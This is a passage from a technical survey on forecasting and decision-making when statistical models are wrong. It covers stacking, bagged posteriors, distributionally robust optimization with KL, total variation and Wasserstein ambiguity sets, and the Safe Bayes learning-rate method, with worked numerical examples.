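In the fair-coin example, a weight w on the 60% model gives a forecast of 0.4 + 0.2w. The log score is best when the forecast equals the observed share of heads, so with 5,006 heads in 10,000 tosses, w is 0.503 and the forecast is 50.06%. Bayesian averaging forecasts nearly 60%. Stacking also solves the earlier problem of a 60% coin with candidates at 50% and 80%, by giving the 80% candidate a weight of about one third. But it needs a reasonable amount of data. After only 100 tosses of the fair coin, the weight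 typically differs from one half by about 0.25.

Yao and colleagues tested stacking on data from a normal distribution with mean 3.4 and variance 1, using eight candidate models with the correct variance and means of 1, 2 and so on up to 8. As the sample grows, Bayesian averaging puts nearly all its weight on the candidate with mean 3, which has a KL divergence of 0.08 from the truth. A 60:40 mixture of the candidates with means 3 and 4 reduces the divergence to about 0.01, but is slightly wider than the true distribution. Over 500 repetitions, stacking had a better average log score than Bayesian averaging except at very small sample sizes.

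With a sample size of 15, they then added more and more copies of the candidate with mean 4. Each copy received its own prior weight, so the Bayesian average shifted toward 4 and its forecasts got worse. The stacked forecast did not change, because the copies made no new mixtures possible.

In another simulation, the outcome depended on 15 variables and each candidate regression used only one of them. Stacking of predictive distributions did best among seven methods across nearly all sample sizes from 5 to 200. Bayesian averaging beat picking a single model in small samples, but lost this advantage as its weight concentrated on one model. When the candidates were regressions of increasing size and the largest was correct, stacking selected the correct one with enough data, but Bayesian averaging did not because of the priors on the models' parameters.

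Stacking can only combine the candidate models it is given. Le and Clarke describe an outcome that is the sum of two unrelated effects, with one candidate model for each effect. If the weights must add up to one, each model gets a weight of one half, and the combined prediction is half the size it should be. They drop this constraint for point predictions, but it must stay for forecast distributions, whose probabilities have to add up to one. Yao and colleagues prefer to fit one larger model containing all the candidates where practical, and this example supports them.

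Large-sample theory is encouraging within those limits. *Frequentist Oracle Properties of Bayesian Stacking Estimators* proves that, for Bayesian linear regressions, the ratio of the loss from stacking to the loss from the best possible weights approaches one as the sample grows. With enough data, stacking therefore does at least as well as the best single candidate, though the loss from even the best weights may still be large.

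*Predictively Oriented Posteriors* (2025) applies a similar idea to the parameters of a single model. In the earlier example of a normal model with variance 1 and data with variance 4, the variance of the ordinary posterior's forecast approaches 1 as the data grow. A distribution over means with variance 3 would give a forecast with the correct variance of 4. The paper's posteriors can stay spread out like this when the model is wrong, and they behave much like ordinary posteriors when it is right.

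### Bagged posteriors

A better forecast doesn't help a biologist who wants to know which tree is correct, since a mixture of trees is not a possible history. Huggins and Miller (2020), in *Reproducible Model Selection Using Bagged Posteriors*, study a repair for that question. They draw M observations with replacement from the original N, compute the posterior weights, repeat this about 100 times, and average the results:

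$$p^*(M_k\mid y)\approx\frac1B\sum_{b=1}^{B}p(M_k\mid y^{(b)})$$

Here y⁽ᵇ⁾ is the b-th of B resampled datasets. If a small change in the data would change which model fits better, the better-fitting model will vary across the resampled datasets and the averaged weight will be moderate. With 5,006 heads in 10,000 tosses, about 55% of full-size resamples contain more heads than tails. The bagged weight on the 60% model is therefore about 0.55, instead of over 0.99.

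Huggins and Miller prove that for two equally wrong models, the ordinary weight goes to 0 or 1 with equal probability. With M = N, the bagged weight still varies a lot, and is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If M grows more slowly than N but faster than the square root of N, the bagged weight converges to one half. They recommend M = N^0.95 as a default, and N^0.75 when the models are clearly wrong and data are plentiful.

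Bagging also helps when one model is somewhat better. Suppose the expected log-odds in its favor are twice their standard deviation. The ordinary posterior then overwhelmingly favors the worse model in about 1 dataset in 44. The bagged posterior gives the worse model more than 90% probability in about 5 datasets in 10,000, according to the theorem's formula with M = N. The paper's text gives 7 in 100,000, which does not match the formula. Bagging takes about 100 times the computation, and when one model is correct, the bagged posterior favors it slightly less strongly than the data justify.

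### Better average forecasts and rare harm

Bhide, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings*, stacked models written by a language model. It wrote 250 candidate programs for each of three hazards (wildfires, inland floods and hurricanes) to predict US counties' annual losses. The researchers fitted the valid programs to data from 20 counties and tested the forecasts on 10 others. For every hazard, Bayesian averaging put at least 99.8% of the weight on one program, while stacking, with a penalty for departing from the Bayesian weights, spread it over two or three.

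Stacking did not improve the forecasts. For hurricanes, it gave 76% and 24% of the weight to two programs and almost none to the one that Bayesian averaging had chosen, yet the two methods' log scores on the test counties were −5.999 and −5.983. Such similar scores are poor evidence about disasters. If only one county in 100 has a loss above a certain size, a random sample of 20 counties will include no such loss 82% of the time, so two forecasts could differ greatly about these losses and still score alike.

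Spreading the weight across models gives some protection. If a model has 24% of the weight, the averaged probability of harm is at least 24% of the probability under that model. The other models can still outweigh a correct warning, though, and neither stacking nor Bayesian averaging is designed to keep weight on the models that predict harm.

Suppose a delivery robot injures someone on 1 trip in 1,000. A low-risk model puts the chance at 1 in 10,000 and a high-risk model at 1 in 100. Each is wrong by a factor of ten, but the low-risk model is closer to the truth in KL divergence by 0.0053 per trip. After 10,000 trips, the odds in its favor are typically about 10²³ to 1, so Bayesian averaging gives it nearly all the weight and understates the danger tenfold. With enough data, stacking on the injury record alone gives the high-risk model about 9% of the weight, which makes the combined forecast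 the correct 1 in 1,000.

But models usually predict other things as well, and stacking gives each model one weight for everything. Suppose both models also forecast travel times, which are normally distributed and unrelated to injuries. The low-risk model forecasts them correctly, while the high-risk model's average is off by one standard deviation. Even with unlimited data, the best stacking weight on the high-risk model then falls to about 1.5%, and the injury forecast falls to about 1 in 4,100. The stacked forecast understates the injury risk fourfold because the high-risk model predicts travel times badly. Choosing separate weights for the injury forecasts would avoid this.

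Separate weights don't help until someone has been hurt. There is a 37% chance that 1,000 trips pass without an injury. Stacking would then give the high-risk model no weight and forecast 1 in 10,000. Bagging changes almost nothing, because every resample of an injury-free record is also injury-free. The log score is very sensitive to injuries, so a single one in those 1,000 trips would move the stacked forecast to 1 in 1,000.

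## Choosing against the worst distribution near the data (2001 to 2018)

Instead of averaging models, an analyst who doubts all of them could ask how bad things would be if the truth differed somewhat from the forecast. Distributionally robust optimization takes a set of distributions, called the ambiguity set and written 𝒫, and picks the action whose expected cost is lowest under the worst distribution in it:

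$$\min_{x}\ \max_{Q\in\mathcal P}\ \mathbb E_Q[c(x,Z)]$$

Here x is the action, Z the uncertain outcome and c the cost. As Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) explain in their survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, the method combines two older ones. Stochastic programming minimizes the expected cost under a single distribution. Classical robust optimization minimizes the worst cost over a set of outcomes, however unlikely they are.

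### Scarf's newsvendor

The idea goes back to 1958, when Herbert Scarf asked how much stock to buy if one knows only the mean and variance of demand. The ambiguity set, which Das (2018) writes out in the slides *Distributionally Robust Newsvendor*, contains every distribution of non-negative demand with that mean and variance.

Suppose a newsvendor buys papers for $1, sells them for $5 and throws away the rest. Demand has mean 100 and standard deviation 20. Scarf's rule is to order 115. The worst distribution for that order has a demand of 90 with probability 80% and 140 with probability 20%, which gives an expected profit of $360. Someone who assumed normal demand would order about 117, so the robust order is close to the usual one here. If each paper sold for $100, running out would be much worse, and the robust order would be about 198, compared with 147 under normal demand.

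Critics call this too conservative because real demand takes more than two values. Das, Dhara and Natarajan (2018) reply in *On the heavy-tail behavior of the distributionally robust newsvendor* that the order matters in practice, not the distribution used to find it. The same order is also optimal when demand follows a suitably scaled Student t distribution with two degrees of freedom, which is smooth and heavy-tailed.

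Moment sets like Scarf's dominated the early research. In 2010 Erick Delage and Yinyu Ye also allowed for error in the estimated mean and covariance. The weakness of these sets is that they are too broad. In the earlier example of a structure that fails under a load above 4, the true failure probability is 0.0017, and the closest normal distribution gives 0.00003. Among all distributions with the same mean and variance, the worst assigns a probability of 1/17, or 0.059, to a load at the failure point. This is a safe estimate, but it is 34 times the true probability. More data cannot reduce it, because it already assumes that the mean and variance are known exactly.

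### Balls around a model

The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent started from a model instead of a few moments. Their *Acknowledging Misspecification in Macroeconomic Theory* (2001) describes economies in which private agents and policymakers know that their models are approximations. In *Robust Control and Model Misspecification* (2004), by Hansen, Sargent and colleagues, a decision maker guards against any distribution within a limited KL divergence of the approximating model. They relate this to an older theory of choice by Gilboa and Schmeidler, in which people judge each action by its expected utility under the worst of several distributions. *Risk ambiguity and misspecification* later separated doubts about the prior from doubts about the likelihood.

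In operations research, Aharon Ben-Tal and colleagues introduced similar sets in 2013, usually centered on the observed data. A KL ball of radius ε around a nominal distribution P contains every Q with KL(Q‖P) ≤ ε. If the data came from such a Q, forecasting with P instead of Q would lower the expected log score by at most ε per observation.

Finding the worst of infinitely many distributions sounds hard, but for a KL ball it reduces to a search over one number. For a fixed action with bounded cost c, pick any λ > 0 and let Q_λ be P reweighted by exp(c/λ), so that costly outcomes become more likely. KL divergence is never negative, so for every Q in the ball

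$$0\le \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,Q_\lambda)=\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)-\frac{\mathbb E_Q[c]}{\lambda}+\log\mathbb E_P\!\left[e^{c/\lambda}\right]$$

Rearranging, and using KL(Q‖P) ≤ ε, shows that the expected cost under Q is at most λε + λ log E_P[exp(c/λ)]. This holds for every λ, so the lowest such value is also a bound. The bound is exact, because Q_λ moves away from P as λ falls, and when its divergence reaches ε both inequalities become equalities for Q = Q_λ. Therefore

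$$\max_{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)\le\varepsilon}\mathbb E_Q[c]=\inf_{\lambda>0}\left\{\lambda\varepsilon+\lambda\log\mathbb E_P\!\left[e^{c/\lambda}\right]\right\}$$

If the ball is large enough to include a distribution that puts all its probability on the costliest outcomes, the formula gives the maximum cost as λ approaches zero. *Bayesian Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2021) derives the same formula from a more general theorem and applies it to a ball around each candidate in a posterior. When costs are unbounded, the worst expected cost can be infinite at any positive radius. This happens if the nominal cost is log-normal, as analysts often assume for financial losses, because the exponential in the formula then has an infinite mean for every λ.

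Hansen and Sargent also use a penalty form, which replaces the limit on divergence with a charge of λ per unit. The same inequality shows that

$$\max_{Q}\left\{\mathbb E_Q[c]-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)\right\}=\lambda\log\mathbb E_P\!\left[e^{c/\lambda}\right]$$

This is the previous formula without the λε term or the search over λ. For a single action, each radius has a penalty that gives the same worst distribution. But that penalty depends on the action and its losses, which matters a great deal when the loss is a rare harm.

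### Small probabilities of harm

Let the cost be 1 if an action causes harm and 0 otherwise, so that the expected cost is the probability of harm. If the nominal probability is p, the worst probability q in a KL ball is the solution above p of

$$q\log\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-p}=\varepsilon$$

With a radius of 0.01, a nominal probability of 0.01 becomes about 0.027 in the worst case. One in a million becomes about 0.0016, nearly 1,600 times as large, and 10⁻¹⁰⁰ becomes about 1 in 22,000. But a probability of exactly zero stays zero at any radius, because a distribution that allows the harm is infinitely far from a model that rules it out. A modeler who rounds a tiny probability down to zero therefore loses all protection against that harm.

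Guarding against every distribution in the ball can also be too cautious to be useful. We could show that the risk is below 1 in 1,000 everywhere in this ball only if the nominal risk were below about 1 in 60 million.

In the penalty form, λ = 0.99 matches a radius of 0.01 when the nominal risk is 0.01. With the same λ, a nominal risk of one in a million rises only to 2.75 in a million, whereas the radius raises it to 0.0016. Matching that increase would require lowering λ to about 0.14. An analyst who tunes λ on common harms and then applies it to rare ones therefore gets almost no extra caution.

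Because q rises with p, using a KL ball of the same radius for every action never changes which of two actions looks more likely to do harm. It can still change the decision if the planner weighs harm against other drawbacks or has a maximum acceptable risk.

### Harm that the model rules out

*Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) criticizes divergence balls for often leaving out relevant distributions. Some divergences avoid the problem with zeros. One option is to reverse the arguments and require KL(P‖Q) ≤ ε. Another is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. With a radius of 0.01, the worst probabilities of harm are:

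| Nominal probability | KL(Q‖P) | KL(P‖Q) | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.027 | 0.031 | 0.020 |
| 0.000001 | 0.0016 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.010 | 0.010 |

The effect of a given radius depends on which distance is used. A radius of 0.01 can raise a probability of 50% to 57% in the KL ball, but only to 51% in the total variation ball. Kuhn and colleagues point out that most work on total variation uses a restricted version of the set, in which any outcome with zero probability under the nominal model keeps zero probability, as the zero in the last row would.

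Neither KL divergence nor total variation considers how close a safe outcome is to a harmful one. Wasserstein distance does. It treats a distribution as a pile of sand and measures the least work needed to reshape one pile into another, counting the amount moved times the distance. For a ball of radius ε > 0, under mild conditions on the cost,

$$\max_{W(Q,P)\le\varepsilon}\mathbb E_Q[c(Z)]=\inf_{\lambda\ge0}\left\{\lambda\varepsilon+\mathbb E_P\!\left[\sup_{z}\big(c(z)-\lambda\,d(z,Z)\big)\right]\right\}$$

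where d(z, Z) is the distance between two outcomes. In words, each outcome Z that the model predicts can move to a worse outcome z, at a price of λ per unit of distance. The best λ is the price at which the average distance moved uses up the budget ε.

Suppose a robot can take one of two routes. The model predicts that on route A the robot always passes 5 cm from the nearest pedestrian, and that on route B it hits someone on 0.5% of trips and otherwise passes 5 m away. A Wasserstein ball with a radius of 1 cm allows collisions on up to 20% of trips on route A, because moving a fifth of the probability by 5 cm is an average move of 1 cm. On route B, it allows only 0.7%. A KL ball of radius 0.01 allows no collisions on route A and up to 1.8% on route B, so a planner using it would choose route A.

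The best shape depends on the errors one expects. If the robot always passes 1 cm closer than predicted, the true distribution is inside the Wasserstein ball, but its total variation distance from the model's prediction for route A is 1, the maximum. If the model instead predicts a gap of 5 m on every trip, but a steering fault causes a collision on 1 trip in 200, the total variation distance is only 0.005, while the Wasserstein distance is 2.5 cm. The 1 cm Wasserstein ball then allows a collision rate of at most 0.2%, less than half the true rate of 0.5%.

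Wasserstein balls can also give extremely cautious results. *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, 2015) gives an example in which the outcome is always exactly 0 and any value above 0 is harmful. The true probability of harm is zero, but the worst-case probability is 1 at every positive radius, because a tiny shift makes every outcome harmful. In a second example, the loss is the square of the outcome, and the worst-case expected loss is infinite, because moving a very small probability a very long way can stay within the radius while raising the expected loss without limit. If the loss has a bounded slope, the worst-case expected loss is at most the nominal expected loss plus the radius times the steepest slope.

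### What the guarantee promises

If the ambiguity set contains the true distribution, every action's true expected loss is at most its worst expected loss over the set. Because this holds for all actions at once, the bound, unlike an ordinary risk estimate, stays valid for whichever action looks best.

The remaining problem is to choose a radius large enough to include the truth. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn center a Wasserstein ball on N independent observations of m uncertain quantities. If extreme values are sufficiently rare and N is large enough, the ball contains the true distribution with probability at least 1 − β when its radius is

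$$\varepsilon_N=\left(\frac{\log(c_1/\beta)}{c_2N}\right)^{1/\max\{m,2\}}$$

The constants c₁ and c₂ depend on m and on how heavy the tails are (the case m = 2 needs a slightly different formula). With β = 0.05, the true expected cost of the chosen action is at most the calculated worst cost in at least 95% of datasets.

Halving the radius takes four times as much data when there is one uncertain quantity and 1,024 times as much when there are ten. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn say that this radius is larger than necessary in practice, partly because the constants are loose and partly because the bound can hold even when the true distribution is outside the ball. They recommend choosing the radius by cross-validation or by resampling the data. This is sensible for ordinary losses but riskier for rare harms, because held-out data in which nobody was hurt provide no evidence for a larger radius.

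If the outcome is continuous, such as a distance, a KL ball centered on the data cannot contain the true distribution, because it contains only distributions over the values already observed. The worst expected cost over the ball can still be a valid confidence bound in large samples, but this requires a separate proof. Kuhn and colleagues review such results, some of which also avoid the heavy data requirements of the Wasserstein formula, but they describe the method's statistical properties as underexplored. The main families of sets have changed little, and *Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) still builds on the standard moment, divergence and Wasserstein sets.

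The reversed KL ball works well for a simple record of injuries. It is centered on the observed injury rate after n independent trips. By a standard inequality, the true rate exceeds the worst rate in the ball in at most a fraction exp(−nε) of datasets. For 95% confidence after 1,000 trips, ε is log(20)/1,000, or about 0.003. If nobody has been hurt, the worst rate is 0.3%. The true rate in the earlier delivery robot example was 0.1%, which is below this bound but ten times the stacked forecast of 0.01%.

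### When the center is a wrong model

These radii shrink as data accumulate because they cover only sampling error. Choosing them this way assumes that future data will follow the same distribution as past data, and that the center of the ball approaches that distribution. If the center is a misspecified model, it approaches the pseudo-true distribution instead, and more data will not reduce the remaining distance to the true distribution.

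In the load example, the KL divergence from the truth to the closest normal distribution is 0.072. A KL ball of that radius around the normal contains the truth, and its worst failure probability is 1.4%, about eight times the true value of 0.17%. A ball of radius 0.01 does not contain the truth, but its worst failure probability, 0.28%, is still above the true value. Any radius above about 0.0053 is enough to bound this one probability.

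The shrinking radius log(20)/n around the fitted normal would fall below that level after about 570 loads. After 3,000 loads the radius would be 0.001 and the worst failure probability within it would be 0.05%, less than a third of the true value. An analyst would need to keep the radius above a fixed minimum, and choosing that minimum requires some idea of how wrong the model could be about loads too rare to appear in the data.

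## Experiments in which Bayesian updating fails, and Safe Bayes (2004 to 2020)

A ball around a fitted model is useful only if the fitting has found one of the model's better candidates. The limit theorems of the 1960s show that the posterior settles on the candidate closest to the truth, but only under certain conditions. From 2004 on, Peter Grünwald and several colleagues showed how badly Bayesian updating can perform without those conditions. Their repair, Safe Bayes, slows the updating and uses the data to decide by how much.

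### A good candidate that never wins

Grünwald and John Langford published the first result in 2004 and a fuller version in 2007. They studied classification, which means predicting a label such as "spam" or "not spam," with a model of infinitely many candidates. One candidate was closer to the truth than all the others and had substantial prior weight, yet they proved that the posterior never concentrates on it. Grünwald and van Ommen recount in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) that some bad candidate always has most of the posterior weight, but which one keeps changing.

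When the model is wrong, evidence against bad candidates builds up more slowly, so they can keep winning. Suppose the candidates are coins with a 20% and an 80% chance of heads. If the real coin lands heads 80% of the time, the 20% candidate fits the data better after 50 tosses in about 1 dataset in 2 million. If the real coin lands heads 60% of the time, the 80% candidate is still closer to the truth, but the 20% candidate fits better in about 6% of datasets. With only two candidates this does little harm, since the chance of error keeps shrinking exponentially. With infinitely many bad candidates, there may always be some that have fit the data better by chance so far, and a fixed prior weight on the good candidate can't make up for that.

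### Regression with half the data at zero

The classification problem was very artificial, so Grünwald and van Ommen looked for the same failure in linear regression, one of the most common models in statistics. Their candidates predict an outcome Y from the first p of 50 covariates (predictor variables):

$$Y_i=\beta_0+\sum_{j=1}^{p}\beta_jX_{ij}+\varepsilon_i,\qquad \varepsilon_i\sim N(0,\sigma^2)$$

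The prior puts probability on every model size p from 0 to 50, with standard priors on the coefficients and the noise variance σ² for each size.

In the correctly specified runs, the covariates were independent standard normal variables. The first four had a coefficient of 0.1, the others had no effect, and the noise variance was 1/40. In the misspecified runs, a fair coin toss determined how each observation was generated. On heads, the outcome and all the covariates were set to zero. On tails, the observation was generated as before, but with a noise variance of 1/20.

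The same candidate is best in both cases. It uses four covariates with the correct coefficients and has a noise variance of 1/40, the average of 1/20 and zero. The model with four covariates starts with about 3% of the prior weight. The only false assumption in the misspecified runs is that the noise is equally large everywhere. There are no outliers, and the exact zeros seem helpful because they lie on the true line.

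The results are averages over 30 runs. When the model was correct, ordinary Bayesian averaging did very well on every measure, and raising the number of covariates to 100 made practically no difference. When the model was wrong, Bayesian averaging had about three times the squared error of the best candidate over the first 100 observations, whereas always predicting zero would have had only 1.8 times. The posterior favored models with far too many covariates and settled on the right size only after about 150 observations. It was also overconfident, with a larger squared error than it predicted. With 100 covariates, recovery took much longer.

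The failure also appeared in Bayesian ridge regression, which uses a single model with all 50 covariates and a prior that pulls the coefficients toward zero, so it does not depend on having many models to choose from. The ridge regression estimates stayed far off until there were about 300 observations. Several non-Bayesian methods for choosing the number of covariates, including cross-validation, had severe problems with the same data.

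### How a mixture of bad candidates wins

An exact zero favors candidates with a small noise variance. Cutting the variance from 1/40 to 1/400 makes a zero about 3.2 times as likely. A small variance would normally make the noisy points less likely, but a candidate with many covariates can pass close to the noisy points already in the data. The zeros don't limit this fit, because the coefficients of the covariates have no effect when every covariate is zero. The posterior therefore shifts toward candidates that follow the noise and have a small noise variance. With 50 covariates, a candidate can fit about 50 noisy points, which is how many there are in 100 observations. That probably explains why the problem starts to ease at around 100 observations, and why it lasts longer with 100 covariates.

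Each of these candidates predicts new noisy points very badly, which should count against it. But the posterior predictive averages many candidates, and their predictions differ wherever the covariates are not zero. The average is therefore narrow where the covariates are zero and wide elsewhere, so it resembles the true distribution more closely than any single candidate can.

For a numerical example, rescale the outcome so that the noisy points have variance 2 and the best candidate has variance 1. Suppose every candidate in the posterior has a noise variance of only 0.1. At the zeros they all predict zero. At the noisy points their predictions have a variance of 0.8 around their average, which is itself off by 1. The averaged forecast then has variance 0.1 at the zeros and 0.9 at the noisy points. Compared with the best candidate, the expected log scores are as follows, with negative numbers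 being better:

| Forecast | At the zeros | At the noisy points | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the candidates | −1.15 | +0.61 | −0.27 |
| One candidate drawn at random | −1.15 | +16.85 | +7.85 |

The mixture gets a better log score than the best single candidate, even though the individual candidates in it predict very badly. Grünwald calls this hypercompression because a log score is also the length of a code for the data, so the mixture compresses the data more than any single candidate could.

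In the same example, the averaged forecast has an expected squared error of 1.5, compared with 1 for the best candidate. It is also overconfident, because its own variances imply an expected squared error of just 0.5.

### Why a good log score is no protection

This is surprising because, for any single candidate in the regression model, a good log score does mean a good prediction of the mean. If R(β) is the expected squared error with coefficients β, then

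$$\mathbb E_g[-\log p(Y\mid X,\beta,\sigma^2)]=\frac{R(\beta)}{2\sigma^2}+\frac12\log(2\pi\sigma^2)$$

For any fixed σ², a lower log score requires a lower squared error. Andrew Barron proved in 1998 that the posterior predictive has a good log score over time, however wrong the model is, if the prior puts enough weight near the best candidate. In this regression, its total log score exceeds the best candidate's by at most about 3 log n plus a constant, or roughly 14 plus a constant after 100 observations. This does not guarantee a squared error close to the best, because the formula linking log score to squared error holds for individual candidates and the posterior predictive is a mixture of them.

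Grünwald and van Ommen draw the model as a curved region with the truth outside it. The best candidate is the point in the region nearest to the truth. A straight line between two distant candidates represents their mixtures. Because the region is curved, this line can leave it and pass closer to the truth than the best candidate does. They call misspecification "bad" if some mixture of candidates is closer to the truth than every single candidate, and "benign" otherwise. Misspecification is always benign in a convex model, because such a model contains all its mixtures.

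Stacking deliberately uses such mixtures, as it did with the 40% and 60% models of a fair coin. In the regression experiment, the posterior ends up as such a mixture, and the coefficients and predicted mean taken from it are poor estimates.

*Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2017), a shorter published version of the study, shows a run in which the posterior predictive was ahead of the best candidate by more than 30 units of log score after about 90 observations. This would have been almost impossible if the data had come from the best candidate. In that case, the likelihood ratio of the posterior predictive to the best candidate would have an expected value of at most 1, so by Markov's inequality it would exceed eᴷ with probability at most e⁻ᴷ. For K = 30, that is less than 1 in 10 trillion.

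Ordinary Bayesian averaging still gives forecasts with a good log score here, even though its posterior describes the world badly. An analyst who only wants such forecasts, for example to compress data, has no reason to change methods.

### The mixability gap

The table's two rows differ by 8.1. This difference, the extra log score from using one randomly drawn candidate in place of the average, is the mixability gap. For observation i, with the expectations taken over the posterior from the first i − 1 observations, it is

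$$\delta_i=\mathbb E_{\theta}\big[-\log p(y_i\mid x_i,\theta)\big]-\Big(-\log\mathbb E_{\theta}\big[p(y_i\mid x_i,\theta)\big]\Big)$$

The gap is never negative, by Jensen's inequality. It is zero only if all the candidates with posterior weight assign the same probability to the observed outcome, so a large gap shows that the posterior still contains candidates that assign it different probabilities.

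Adding up the gaps can reveal a problem that the latest posterior does not show. When the coin is fair and the candidates are 40% and 60% heads, the posterior after 10,000 tosses nearly always puts almost all its weight on one candidate. But the odds return to even from time to time, and each return adds to the total gap. The total grows like the square root of the number of tosses and averages about 15 after 10,000. If the coin landed heads 60% of the time, the expected total would stay below about 0.7 for any number of tosses.

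Grünwald and van Ommen prove a general version of this contrast. If there are countably many candidates with bounded likelihood ratios, and the prior meets a mild condition, a Bayesian who trusts the model should expect the gap at observation n to shrink about as fast as (log n)/n. A large total gap is therefore evidence against the model. Their regression does not meet the theorem's conditions, so the total is only an informal guide there.

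### The Safe Bayes algorithm

Safe Bayes uses a power posterior, which raises the likelihood to a power η, the learning rate:

$$\pi(\theta\mid y_{1:n},\eta)\propto\pi(\theta)\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(y_i\mid x_i,\theta)^{\eta}$$

With η = 1 this is the ordinary posterior, and with η = 0 it stays at the prior. An η of 0.25 makes four observations count as much as one normally would. The difficulty is to choose η without knowing the truth. Grünwald proposed this procedure in 2012:

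1. Take a grid of learning rates. The regression experiments used 1, 2^(−1/3), 2^(−2/3) and so on down to 2^(−8).
2. For each η, go through the data in order. Before each observation, compute the power posterior from the observations so far.
3. Record the expected log score on the next observation if one drew a single candidate at random from that posterior and forecast with it.
4. Add up these scores and choose the η with the lowest total.

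A Bayesian's first instinct would be to score the averaged forecast instead. The two criteria differ only in the order of the logarithm and the expectation:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb E_\theta\big[-\log p(y_i\mid x_i,\theta)\big]\qquad\text{versus}\qquad\sum_{i=1}^{n}-\log\mathbb E_\theta\big[p(y_i\mid x_i,\theta)\big]$$

The order matters because the second criterion favors hypercompression. The bad posterior in the table scores 0.27 per observation better on that criterion than a posterior concentrated on the best candidate, but 7.85 worse on the first. Mixing can't improve the first criterion, because a candidate drawn at random from the posterior has an expected log score no better than the best candidate's. The total is therefore low only if most of the weight is on candidates that are good individually. In the experiments, using the second criterion gave an η close to 1 and did not help.

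With 100 observations from the misspecified regression, Safe Bayes chose an η of about 0.4 in most runs. It quickly found the right number of covariates, and its squared error fell from the start. It needed about twice as many observations as in the correctly specified runs, as one would expect if half of the observations carry almost no information. Adding another 50 covariates hardly affected it. When the model was correct, Safe Bayes was slightly worse than ordinary averaging, though it beat ordinary Bayesian ridge regression because the true coefficients were much smaller than is typical under the prior.

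A variant scores each candidate η at the posterior mean instead of at a random draw. It usually had a lower squared error but overestimated its errors, and neither version was better overall. Both depend on the order of the data, which is a drawback if the order is arbitrary. Researchers have since proposed other ways to choose η.

### What the theorems guarantee

Grünwald proved in 2012 that Safe Bayes finds the best candidate if two conditions hold. The prior must put enough weight near that candidate, and there must be a fixed number v such that no observation is more than v times as likely under one candidate as under another. Then, for any δ > 0, the weight on candidates whose KL divergence from the truth exceeds the minimum by δ or more goes to zero with probability one.

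The theorem applies to the average of the posteriors computed after each observation, not to the final posterior. Normal regression also violates its bounded-ratio condition, because a sufficiently extreme outcome can be arbitrarily more likely under one line than another. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the experiments that made the method known. In *Supplementary material of “Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models”*, Grünwald and van Ommen say that trusting the algorithm beyond the proven cases "requires a leap of faith," but they suspect that neither the averaging nor the bounded-ratio condition is necessary.

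Other results say when a suitable η exists. The main requirement is the central condition, which says that for some η̄ > 0 and every candidate θ,

$$\mathbb E_g\!\left[\left(\frac{p(Y\mid X,\theta)}{p(Y\mid X,\theta^*)}\right)^{\bar\eta}\right]\le 1$$

where θ* is the best candidate. A correct model satisfies this with η̄ = 1. For the real coin with a 60% chance of heads and candidates at 50% and 80%, the largest power that satisfies the condition is about 0.38.

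If η is at or below η̄, the power posterior is identical to the ordinary posterior of a reweighted model. In that model θ* corresponds to the true distribution, so the standard results for correctly specified models apply. Learning is slower by a factor of about 1/η, so the best η is usually just below η̄.

Grünwald and Nishant Mehta turned this into a bound on the distance between a random draw from the power posterior and the best candidate. *Safe-Bayesian Generalized Linear Regression* (De Heide, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2020) then showed that the central condition holds for generalized linear models, a family that includes logistic regression for yes-or-no outcomes. The noise can be badly misspecified as long as extreme outcomes are exponentially rare, which is always true when the outcome is a label. With d parameters and n observations, the bound shrinks like (d log n)/n, nearly the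 best rate possible even for a correct model. This shows that some η works, but still not that the algorithm will find it.

The same paper extends the experiments to the Bayesian lasso, whose prior favors coefficients near zero. Ordinary Bayes with this prior had succeeded in the 2014 setting, but it also fitted the noise when De Heide and colleagues replaced the covariates with sine and cosine waves and again set half the points to zero. A better prior is therefore not always enough to prevent the failure. With η = 0.25, the lasso did very well, and the variance of its forecasts was nearly constant, as the model assumes.

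### Is the example too contrived?

Grünwald and van Ommen call their experiment "evilly chosen," and exact zeros would be easy to notice in practice, so they tried milder versions. When only a quarter of the points were zeros, or when they replaced the zeros with small random values that had one fifth of the usual spread, ordinary averaging still had trouble, but less. With true coefficients ten times as large, it recovered soon after 50 observations. A less informative prior, following published guidelines, prevented the failure when half the points were zeros, but the failure returned when three quarters were zeros, with errors about 20 times as large as before.

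There is less evidence from real data. Grünwald and van Ommen cite a preliminary study by de Heide of daily maximum temperatures at Seattle's airport and of air pollution in London, where the amount of noise appears to vary. Ordinary Bayes overfitted both datasets, and Safe Bayes did substantially better. The 2020 paper reports two real datasets on which ordinary Bayes did much worse than a power posterior with the right η, both with the lasso and with another prior that favors few large coefficients. In an earlier thesis, however, ordinary Bayes did somewhat better than Safe Bayes on most of the real datasets. The thesis is weak evidence against the method, because it used a hybrid of two versions of Safe Bayes, and this hybrid also did poorly in the simulations. These studies show that the problem can occur in practice, but they don't show how often it does.

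For this experiment, the right remedy is probably a model that lets the noise vary with the covariates. Ordinary averaging works well when the noise is constant, and it also worked when the researchers fixed the noise variance well above its best value, which keeps any candidate's predictions from being too precise at the zeros. Grünwald and van Ommen agree that anyone who looked at these data would probably choose a different model, but they worry about cases where the fault is harder to see. Safe Bayes can help there, because an η far below 1 suggests that something in the model needs fixing. Finding and fixing the fault, when possible, is better than learning slowly from a model known to be wrong.

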